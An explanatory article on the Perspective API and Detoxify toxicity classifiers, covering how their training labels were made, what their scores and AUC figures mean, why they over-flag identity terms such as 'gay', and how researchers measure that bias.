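# Detoxify and Perspective API as toxicity detectors: identity bias, the unbiased and multilingual versions, and performance on unfamiliar text

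## What are Perspective API and Detoxify, and what do their scores mean?

Perspective API and Detoxify are free tools that score the toxicity of a short text, such as an online comment, from 0 to 1. A higher score means the text more closely resembles comments that human raters marked as toxic. Perspective is a web service that other programs call over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Detoxify is a package of open models that anyone can download and run. Unitary, a content-moderation company, first released it in 2020.

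Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Both tools learned to recognise such comments from examples labelled by paid raters. The examples came mostly from Wikipedia talk pages (where editors discuss articles) and the comment sections of news sites. Researchers compare new systems against the two tools, and also use them to measure toxicity in collections of text too large for people to read.

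### Perspective's origins and purpose

Jigsaw began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The group concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and that idea became part of the definition of toxicity. Conversation AI built the tool with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. Jigsaw released it on 23 February 2017, and *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* (Roberts, 2017) covered it in Fortune the same day.

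Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) names The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as the first testers of Perspective API. Staff moderators at the Times reviewed every comment, so the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. Rieder and Skop report that the Times shared an archive of 16 million moderated comments with Jigsaw, and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* credits the tool with tripling the number of articles open for comment. Publishers could use the scores to send doubtful comments to a moderator, warn people as they typed, or let readers sort a thread. Conversation AI advised against removing comments automatically, because "the models make too many errors".

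Besides toxicity, Perspective returns scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. It scores each text without using the article or the earlier comments in the thread. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processes only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. Early versions turned each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fed the sequence into a neural network; Jigsaw later switched to a multilingual design. The scores don't measure whether a text is accurate. On the 2017 demonstration page, "Climate changes naturally" got a low score and "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" got a high one.

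Usage figures for Perspective API vary with the year. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2021 Jigsaw statement, report a peak of 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's own retrospective reports almost two billion a day, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. The service appealed to researchers because it was free and quick and needed no preparation of the text.

### How raters' answers become labels

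To make training data, Jigsaw showed comments to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and asked them to rate each comment's toxicity. The workers chose among four answers, which Hanu and Thewlis, in *Detoxify*, the project's own page, give in roughly these terms:

- **Very toxic:** very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to make you leave the discussion or stop sharing your view.
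- **Toxic:** rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to have that effect.
- **Hard to say.**
- **Not toxic.**

The workers also answered separate questions about profanity, threats, insults and attacks on identity groups. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google and Jigsaw staff, includes a later version of the form. The form's instructions for the question about insulting or negative language were to lean towards "yes" or "I'm not sure" when in doubt. Candidates for that study first had to get at least 75% right on a set of screening questions, and they saw explanations when they answered wrongly. The raters therefore differed somewhat from ordinary readers, because they had practised applying Jigsaw's categories before their answers counted.

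In Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments that Jigsaw labelled and published, a comment's toxicity label is the fraction of raters who called it "toxic" or "very toxic", according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes the same procedure for Perspective, with three to ten raters per comment. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6. Rieder and Skop report that the Wikipedia comments had ten or more raters each.

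Tasks that need a yes-or-no label require a threshold for that fraction. Jigsaw's 2019 competition counted a comment as toxic at 0.5 or above, according to Hugging Face's description of the data. A comment that half the raters found toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all of them did, and a comment that four out of ten found toxic is labeled non-toxic.

The public definition also doesn't match the rating instructions. The definition requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues object that the rating scheme accepts either part. The instruction that Rieder and Skop quote covers a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Under that wording, a rater can mark a crude joke as toxic even if nobody would leave over it, or a polite remark if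 it would make people leave.

The wording on Detoxify's page is closer to the public definition because it joins the two parts. Jigsaw published only part of its labelling procedure, so it is unclear which version each group of raters used. But Conversation AI also uses "or" when it describes the score as measuring similarity to comments that people have said are toxic or likely to make them leave. The looser reading, in which either part is enough, is therefore more likely for Perspective, and a high score may reflect only rude vocabulary.

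### Thresholds, errors and AUC

To turn a score into a decision, moderators usually pick a threshold and count every text above it as toxic. A harmless text above the threshold is a false positive, and a toxic text below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses.

In an invented example, a detector scores seven comments. The three toxic comments score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and the four harmless ones score 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

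| Threshold | Harmless comments flagged | False positive rate | Toxic comments missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 2 of 3 | 67% |

No threshold classifies all seven comments correctly, because one harmless comment scores higher than one toxic comment. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

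AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. For example, three toxic and four non-toxic comments can be paired in twelve ways. If the toxic comment scores higher in eleven of those pairs, the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A model that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.0. In many tables, the AUC is multiplied by 100.

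AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool can have an excellent AUC and still be useless at the chosen threshold. Halving all seven scores leaves the AUC at 0.92 but lowers the highest score to 0.475, so a moderator who keeps the threshold at 0.5 misses every toxic comment.

### Detoxify and the three competitions

Soon after Perspective's launch, users found that it gave high toxicity scores to neutral sentences such as "I am a gay black woman". Jigsaw responded in part by inviting outsiders to build better models in three contests on Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning competitions.

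Entrants in the first contest, in 2018, had to build a model that could distinguish several kinds of toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the data were about 160,000 Wikipedia talk-page comments rated by 5,000 crowd workers. About 4,500 teams took part. The 2019 contest used Civil Comments, with extra labels for the identity groups mentioned in some comments, and rewarded models that did not rate a comment as more toxic just because it mentioned a group. In 2020, entrants had to build a model for several languages from English training data.

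Unitary's staff noticed that none of the contestants had released a trained model, so they borrowed ideas from the best entries, trained one model for each of the three competitions and published them all. Unitary's Laura Hanu, James Thewlis and Sasha Haco describe this in their 2021 Scientific American article, *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. The top Kaggle entries were ensembles, which average the outputs of many models. Unitary chose single models, which score slightly lower but which a programmer can load with one line of code.

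Each Detoxify model starts from a base network, a transformer that Google or Facebook had trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Unitary then trained it further on the labelled comments. The table lists the current versions, with figures from Hanu and Thewlis.

| Model | Base network | Training data | Output labels | Metric and test set | Score | Best Kaggle entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
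| Original | BERT | Wikipedia comments (2018) | toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack | Mean AUC over the six labels, Wikipedia comments | 98.64 | 98.86 |
| Unbiased | RoBERTa | Civil Comments (2019) and Wikipedia comments | the same six, plus sexually explicit | AUC combined with a measure of identity bias, Civil Comments | 93.74 | 94.73 |
| Multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | Both collections, including translations into six languages | the same seven | AUC for toxicity alone, comments in six languages other than English | 92.11 | 95.36 |

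The original model has the highest score in the table, but the scores don't show which model would do best on a given set of English comments, because each is a different metric on a different test set. The original model's 98.64 is an average over six labels, on comments from the same source as its training data. The unbiased model's 93.74 includes its performance on comments that mention particular identity groups, where such models do worst. The multilingual model's 92.11 comes from comments in French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, languages the original model was not trained on.

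Scores within a row can be compared, since Detoxify and the Kaggle entries faced the same test. Detoxify trails the best entry by 0.22 points in the first competition, 0.99 in the second and 3.25 in the third. Using a single model thus lowered the score slightly in English and more across languages. Unitary also offers smaller versions of the original and unbiased models, which score 98.28 and 93.36 respectively.

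Unitary still maintains the software but has not retrained the models for five years. The latest update in the change log, dated 14 October 2026, makes the package work with current versions of Python and its machine-learning libraries. It also adds a configuration for training on ModernBERT, a newer base network, but the log lists no finished model that uses it. The most recent weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) date from September 2021 for the unbiased model and October 2021 for the multilingual one, so a test run on them in 2022 still describes what users download today. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a public change log, so a test result for Perspective holds only for the date of the test.

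Many people get the Detoxify models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts them, rather than from Unitary's package. The Hugging Face page counted 74,822 downloads in one month in mid-2026. According to Hanu's *Detoxify* model card on that page, the two sources give different results. The card lists 93.64 for the unbiased model, which was its score before the 2021 retraining. A paper that reports "Detoxify" results without naming the source may well have used the older weights.

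### Why 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object

Perspective's documentation said that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates "that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic", according to a passage a user copied into a GitHub question to Unitary. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of toxic content on Twitter, adopts this interpretation, taking 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge the content toxic.

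The idea comes from the labels, each of which is the share of raters who called a comment toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, if seven out of ten people call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. A model that reproduced its labels perfectly would do this, at least for people like the raters.

But Jigsaw converts the model's raw output before Perspective returns it. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never slopes downwards, so a higher raw output never becomes a lower score. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold whenever Jigsaw updated the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw fits the scores to a collection that is half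 toxic and half non-toxic. At best, then, a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the texts with that score in such a collection are toxic. It does not give the share of readers who would find any one of those texts toxic.

It also fails as a statement about texts wherever toxic comments are in the minority, which is nearly everywhere. In an even split, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. To carry this over to a forum where a fraction *p* of comments is toxic, multiply by the odds of toxicity there:

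odds of toxicity = (score / (1 − score)) × (*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become 4 × (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. If 10% are toxic, the probability is 31%. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the forum otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's collection. If they don't, the real probability could be higher or lower.

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap using tweets to and about candidates in the 2017 British general election. From the 8.93 million they collected, they drew 1,000, with 50 from each band of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators applied Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided each label. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, but a tweet that scored about 0.7 had only a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

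By the formula above, an even split between toxic and non-toxic comments in Jigsaw's collection and a toxic share of 10% among the tweets would be enough to produce that figure. Other differences may also contribute. Tweets at politicians differ from Wikipedia comments, and the annotators had their own standards. One of the five found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103, so "the share of readers who would object" depends heavily on which readers you ask.

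*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that toxic comments did not outnumber benign ones in its sample at any level of Perspective's score, even the highest. The study deliberately picked many comments that people disagreed about, which makes any classifier look worse, so the finding can't be assumed to hold for ordinary comment sections.

Researchers disagree about whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text, cites the isotonic regression as grounds for treating the score as a probability, and counts anything above 0.5 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. Both views are partly right, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores, but to a mixture that no real forum resembles. Researchers who want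 probabilities have to recalibrate the scores on a sample of their own texts. When Vidgen and colleagues did so, the average squared error on held-out tweets fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Giving every tweet a score of 0.5 would also produce an error of 0.25.

The score does not measure severity either. A mild insult that every rater recognises can outscore a serious threat in careful language. Detoxify shows this most clearly because its scores cluster near the extremes. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, and the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. The 99.70% is the model's confidence that the sentence resembles comments labelled toxic, not an estimate of how many readers would want to leave a discussion because of it.

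Users therefore have to choose a threshold themselves. Jigsaw recommended 0.8 to moderators, while Unitary suggested starting at 0.7 for Detoxify and adjusting it to the user's tolerance for each kind of error. Among the 3,700 tweets to one election candidate, Ivan Lewis, Vidgen and colleagues counted two toxic ones at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7, so a reported number of toxic tweets is incomplete without its threshold.

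### How researchers use the scores

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and followed citations from datasets to find 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers use Perspective as a baseline and test it against human labels, usually alongside their own model. Another 61 use it to evaluate large language models, for example by scoring what a chatbot writes. In 50 papers, social scientists use it to measure online discussion, and 29 papers use it to filter toxic text out of language models' training data. The remaining 18 critique the tool.

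The total is probably too low, since the researchers could not obtain 57 of the papers they wanted to read. The categories are also somewhat uncertain. One author sorted the papers by hand, and the labels from a language model used as a check matched the author's on type of use about 80% of the time, although reviewing the disagreements changed only three labels. Neither problem changes the main pattern, which is that 140 of the 241 papers use Perspective as their measuring instrument, so its errors directly affect their findings.

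The 83 baseline papers test Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues doubt that these tests establish what it measures. If a benchmark is labeled for hate speech or offensive language, a good result shows only that Perspective's scores track that other concept. Toxicity labels are often based on Jigsaw's own rating scheme, so agreement with them shows that the model has learned that scheme.

The survey describes Detoxify as the most used open alternative but has no matching count for it. Some researchers run both tools and are reassured when they agree. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.85 on English tweets, compared with 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The higher figure is weak evidence that either tool is right, because Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw collected and labelled. The two tools are therefore likely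 to share many of their mistakes.

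## Why do models trained on comments score identity terms as toxic?

Models trained on comments score words such as "gay" as toxic mainly because those words appear far more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. With few harmless examples, a model learns to associate toxicity with the word rather than with the attack around it. Jigsaw's researchers gave this explanation in 2017. Later experiments support most of it but also show that a newer model can learn the association before it is trained on any labelled comments.

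The problem became public in 2017, when Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* reported that Perspective rated "I am a man" among the least toxic phrases and "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that comments containing phrases like the latter were also likely to contain swear words or other offensive language.

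Jigsaw researchers had noticed the same thing in their own early models, which gave unreasonably high scores to "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data and tested a remedy. They say a model has identity-term bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. This definition depends only on the words in a comment, not on who wrote it, so it leaves out errors caused by a writer's dialect.

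### How often identity terms appear in toxic comments

The training set held 127,820 Wikipedia talk page comments that raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

Bayes' rule turns those two figures into the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

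P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

The calculation also requires the share of all comments that were toxic. This was 9.6% in the test set and should be similar in the training set, since both came from the same collection. The share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is then 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. That is about 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones, out of 640.

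The same calculation for other terms gives the last column of this table.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
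| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A comment containing "homosexual" was thus four times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, while one containing "atheist" was slightly less likely than average. These estimates are rough because the published shares are rounded, mostly to a single digit. The true figure for "gay" could be from about 44% to 75%, but it is higher than the figure for "atheist" even allowing for rounding.

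According to *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from Google's machine-learning course material, Jigsaw audited the training data and found that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the Wikipedia counts, this is true only of "gay". Google may have been describing Perspective's wider training data, which also included news-site comments. Either way, a term can mislead a model even if most comments containing it are not toxic, as long as the toxic share is much higher than for other words.

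### Why the model learns the word and not the attack

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled comments. In this collection, 58% of the comments containing "gay" are labelled toxic, so raising the score of every comment that contains the word is an easy way to reduce those errors.

The network could do better by using context to learn, for example, that "gay" among a string of insults differs from "gay" in a discussion of marriage law. But only harmless comments containing the word penalise the shortcut of treating it as toxic, and there were about 270 of those, or 0.2% of the training set. Dixon and colleagues write that with too little data, the model has "no error signal that would require these distinctions". They describe the result as overfitting, which means learning a pattern that fits the training examples but fails on other text.

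Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, a data engineering conference, give an example of such a failure: "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82. The sentence contains no attack, so the identity terms probably raised the score.

Short comments make the problem worse, partly because toxic comments tend to be short. "Gay" was in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, about 0.23% of non-toxic ones, so seeing the word multiplies the odds of toxicity by roughly 13. This raises the probability of toxicity from 9.6% to the 58% above. If 20% of short comments were toxic (an invented figure) and the multiplier stayed the same, a short comment containing "gay" would have a 76% chance of being toxic.

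A short sentence also contains little evidence that it isn't toxic. In "I am a gay man", the other four words are so common that they provide almost no evidence either way. A long comment about a film or a court case has dozens of ordinary words that can lower the score.

### Adding harmless passages from Wikipedia

If the imbalance causes the bias, correcting it should reduce the bias. Dixon and colleagues tried this without paying raters to label more comments:

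1. They grouped the comments by length and, within each group, compared the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments containing each term.
2. For the terms with the worst imbalance, they worked out how many more non-toxic examples would bring the toxic share down to the level of the whole dataset.
3. They took passages containing those terms from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that encyclopedia text is not toxic. When they had 1,000 passages labelled as a check, 99.5% were non-toxic.
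4. They added 4,620 passages to the original comments and trained the model again.

The counts suggest that balancing "gay" alone took more than two thirds of the added passages. For the 370 toxic comments containing "gay" to make up only 9.6% of all comments with the word, there would have to be about 3,800 such comments. The dataset had 640, so it needed roughly 3,200 more, ignoring length.

Matching the lengths mattered because the network was sensitive to text length. If all the new passages had been long, it could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and kept flagging it in short ones.

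Adding any encyclopedia text might change a model, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages. These were about as long as the targeted passages, according to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the project's code repository. The baseline model had no added text. All three models had the same design, a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short sequences of words. The researchers trained each one ten times because results vary from run to run.

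The researchers tested the models on 77,000 sentences, which they generated by inserting identity terms into templates. Half were harmless, such as "Muslim people are just like everyone else", and half were toxic, such as "Muslim people are gross and universally terrible". Each term went into the same templates, so a difference between two terms' error rates came from the terms themselves. The researchers set each model's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

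They summarised the differences between terms in a sum called the equality difference. For false positives it is:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing the term *t*, and the sum runs over all the terms. Suppose four terms appear in equal numbers of sentences and have false positive rates of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The overall rate is 25%, so the sum is 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.70. A sum of zero means that every term has the same false positive rate, though that rate could still be high. The false negative version is calculated the same way, using false negative rates.

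| Measure | Baseline | Targeted passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference for false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference for false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

Adding the targeted passages reduced the false positive sum by 29% and the false negative sum by 16%, and it also improved pinned AUC. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding random passages brought no improvement, so the gain came from the identity terms in the added text rather than the amount of text.

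The sums probably combine all ten training runs, because each term can contribute at most 1 per run and about 50 terms could not produce 74.13 in a single run. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the remedy and 11 points after it. The remedy achieved this useful reduction by enlarging the training set by less than 4%, but most of the bias remained.

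### How much the imbalance explains

The remaining bias could mean that the remedy corrected the imbalance imperfectly, since encyclopedia articles are not written like comments, or that the bias has other causes. The term "bisexual" suggests other causes. It was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, yet it comes second, after "queer", in Dixon and colleagues' chart of false positive rates, which appears to list terms from most to least affected.

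Word vectors may account for this, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. They are the lists of numbers that represent words in such a network, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Conversation AI's code for the toxicity models loads GloVe, a set of word vectors made in advance from other text. The vector for "bisexual" would be close to those for "gay" and "lesbian", so a network that learned to treat those two words as toxic would tend to treat "bisexual" the same way.

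Critics also suspected that Perspective picked up prejudices from text other than the comments. ConceptNet, a project that makes word vectors, complained in the blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to first names such as "DeShawn". Jigsaw's team replied that this was a side effect of how the system handled words missing from its vocabulary. But according to the post, typical white American names were all in the vocabulary, so even if Jigsaw's explanation is right, the error affected one group more than another.

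#### What a model learns before it sees the comments

The question matters more for Detoxify because its base networks learned from other text before Unitary trained them on comments. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) examined the two stages separately. They used RoBERTa, the base network of Detoxify's unbiased model, and the same Wikipedia comments as Jigsaw's researchers. To measure RoBERTa's associations before training on comments, they had it complete sentences about each group and scored how negative its completions were.

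Both stages were related to false positives, but the labelled comments mattered more. A 10% increase in the toxic share of a term's mentions went with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. A large increase (one standard deviation) in negative associations from the first stage went with a rate only 3.7% higher. The analysis also controlled for length, because longer comments were less likely to be flagged by mistake.

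That result fits Jigsaw's explanation, but the next experiment complicates it. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the training data, RoBERTa's pattern of bias across terms stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern (1 would mean identical). Removing only the toxic mentions left a correlation of 0.99. The level of bias may still have fallen somewhat, since they also estimate a 7.2% lower false positive rate for each 10% cut in a term's mentions.

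By contrast, when a network with no earlier training was trained on comments without any identity terms, its pattern of bias had almost no correlation (0.09) with the original. But a small number of comments mentioning a word like "gay" was enough to bring the usual bias back.

Either pre-training or training on comments can by itself teach a model to associate identity terms with toxicity. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult, and their model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Deleting comments from the later training data can't undo what a model learned in pre-training. But the experiment does not show that Jigsaw's remedy would fail on a pre-trained network, because it removed identity comments, whereas Jigsaw's researchers added harmless ones.

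Trying to remove bias from the base network before training it on comments doesn't seem to help much either. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tried to remove associations with gender, race and religion from three base networks, then trained them on about 160,000 of Jigsaw's comments with identity labels. On most measures the resulting models were no fairer. The technique may have been too superficial to remove the associations.

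Elsafoury and colleagues also compared the imbalance in the comments with the resulting gaps in false positive rates between groups. The correlation was 0.98 for one network, 0.81 for another and about zero for the third. These correlations are weak evidence because the study covered only gender, race and religion, and none of them was statistically significant.

#### How people collect the comments

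Jigsaw's counts come from one dataset, and how researchers assemble a dataset affects how toxic a word looks. Suppose "gay" stays 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. Then 11% of comments containing the word are toxic in a dataset where 1% of all comments are toxic, and 93% are in a dataset where half are. A team that seeks out abuse to get enough examples therefore strengthens the link between the word and the toxic label, even if every label is right.

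Training data collected to protect one group from abuse can create this bias more directly. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the example of comments marked as Islamophobic. Nearly all of them contain words like "Muslims" or "Islam", so a model trained on them can learn to treat those words as signs of toxicity.

#### Whether the raters were prejudiced

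Raters could also cause the bias by marking harmless comments as toxic because they mention a group. Google reports that Jigsaw checked the raters' labels and found them accurate. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning* adds that perfectly representative raters would not solve the problem. If every training comment that mentions sexuality is an attack, a model trained on correct labels will still score the whole topic as toxic.

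However, a comment's label depends partly on who rates it. Goyal and colleagues compared African American raters and LGBTQ raters with a control group who were neither. According to the summary on Perspective API's website, raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled identity-related comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, all else being equal.

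That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters from outside the group produced the false positives. If LGBTQ+ people call more comments toxic, leaving them out should lead to fewer toxic labels. But the figure covers comments of all kinds, and LGBTQ+ raters might still be less likely than others to call a harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man" toxic.

The best evidence on raters' stereotypes comes from research on hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The participants then judged 56 posts about those groups from the social network Gab. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts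 about it as hateful. The effect is small, and earlier annotators had disagreed about the posts. The result suggests that prejudice makes raters overlook attacks on groups they look down on, which would lead to missed abuse more than to false positives.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a classifier on 27,665 Gab posts labelled by trained annotators. It made more false positives for groups whose names had word vectors further from those of words for warmth and competence. It flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" and only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist", although some terms occurred in very few posts. These results can't separate the annotators' prejudices from the other causes, because both the word vectors and the posts reflect how people write about a group.

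Nobody has measured prejudice among the raters of Jigsaw's data. Elsafoury and colleagues left rater bias out of their comparison because they had no information about the raters, and Conversation AI gives privacy as one reason for knowing so little about them. The imbalance is therefore the best-supported cause, though prejudice among the raters could plausibly contribute.

#### The skew in Perspective's later scores

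*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), published four years after the Wikipedia study, reports a similar imbalance in Perspective's scores for text written by a language model. "Gay" occurred in 4.1% of the passages that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all passages. The ratio is about six, the same as in the Wikipedia training data.

The ratio does not prove that the scores were wrong, because the language model may have used "gay" mostly in abusive text. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 passages and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic, and 34% to be unclear.

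### A biased model and an unfair use of it

Dixon and colleagues distinguish between a biased model and an unfair use of one. The bias is in the model's scores, but whether it harms anyone, and whom, depends on what a website does with those scores. Their example is a model that scores comments containing "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic.

If a site automatically removes every comment that scores above a threshold, people can no longer discuss subjects for which they would naturally use the word "gay". Conversation AI advised publishers against this kind of removal. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner, and people who did not use the word are at a disadvantage because their comments wait longer. If the moderators publish each batch all at once, the bias may make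 no difference to any of the writers.

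## How is identity bias in a toxicity model measured?

Researchers measure identity bias by comparing a model's scores for comments that mention a group with its scores for comments that don't. BPSN AUC is the most useful of these comparisons for catching false positives. It is the probability that a harmless comment mentioning the group scores lower than a toxic comment that doesn't mention it. Jigsaw researchers introduced this measure in 2019 because ordinary AUC can be high even when a model flags many harmless comments about one group.

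### Why ordinary AUC can miss the bias

Such errors hardly change overall AUC because few comments mention any one group. Jigsaw's 2019 competition had 194,640 test comments, according to TensorFlow's catalogue page *jigsaw unintended bias*. *MAFIA* (2024), a paper on debiasing language models, reports that only 1,065 of them had a label for gay or lesbian people. Even if a model scored every harmless comment in that group above every toxic comment in the test, its overall AUC would fall by no more than about 0.006.

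Calculating AUC separately for each group doesn't show whether a model gives one group inflated scores. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gave much higher scores to comments containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not the comments were toxic. Within each group, toxic comments still usually scored higher than harmless ones, so all three AUCs were 0.93. The AUC for the combined groups was only 0.79, because harmless comments containing "short" scored higher than many toxic comments from the other two groups. The lower combined AUC suggests a problem but doesn't identify which group has the inflated scores.

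### Pinned AUC and its flaw

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix this with pinned AUC. For each group, they mixed equal numbers of comments from that group and from the whole dataset, then calculated the AUC of the mixture. In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two terms, so the right group had the lowest score. Pinned AUC also needed no threshold, unlike the equality difference that the team used on its template sentences.

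Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warned against using pinned AUC on real comments in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. The AUC of the mixture is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each way of pairing a toxic comment with a harmless one. The weights depend on the number of pairs of each kind, and therefore on the share of the group's comments that are toxic. This table gives the weights when half of the whole dataset is toxic.

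| Source of the toxic comment | Source of the harmless comment | Weight if 1/2 of the group's comments are toxic | Weight if 2/3 are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | Whole dataset | 25% | 26% |
| Group | Group | 25% | 23% |
| Whole dataset | Group | 25% | 17% |
| Group | Whole dataset | 25% | 34% |

In pinned AUC, false positives show up mainly when a harmless comment from the group is compared with a toxic comment from the whole dataset and scores higher. The weight of these comparisons falls from 25% to 17% as the share of the group's comments that are toxic rises. Pinned AUC can therefore understate false positives most for the groups that people attack most often.

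To demonstrate the flaw, Borkan and colleagues randomly deleted half of their harmless template sentences containing "gay". They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The pinned AUC of Perspective's first toxicity model rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for "gay", although the model had not changed.

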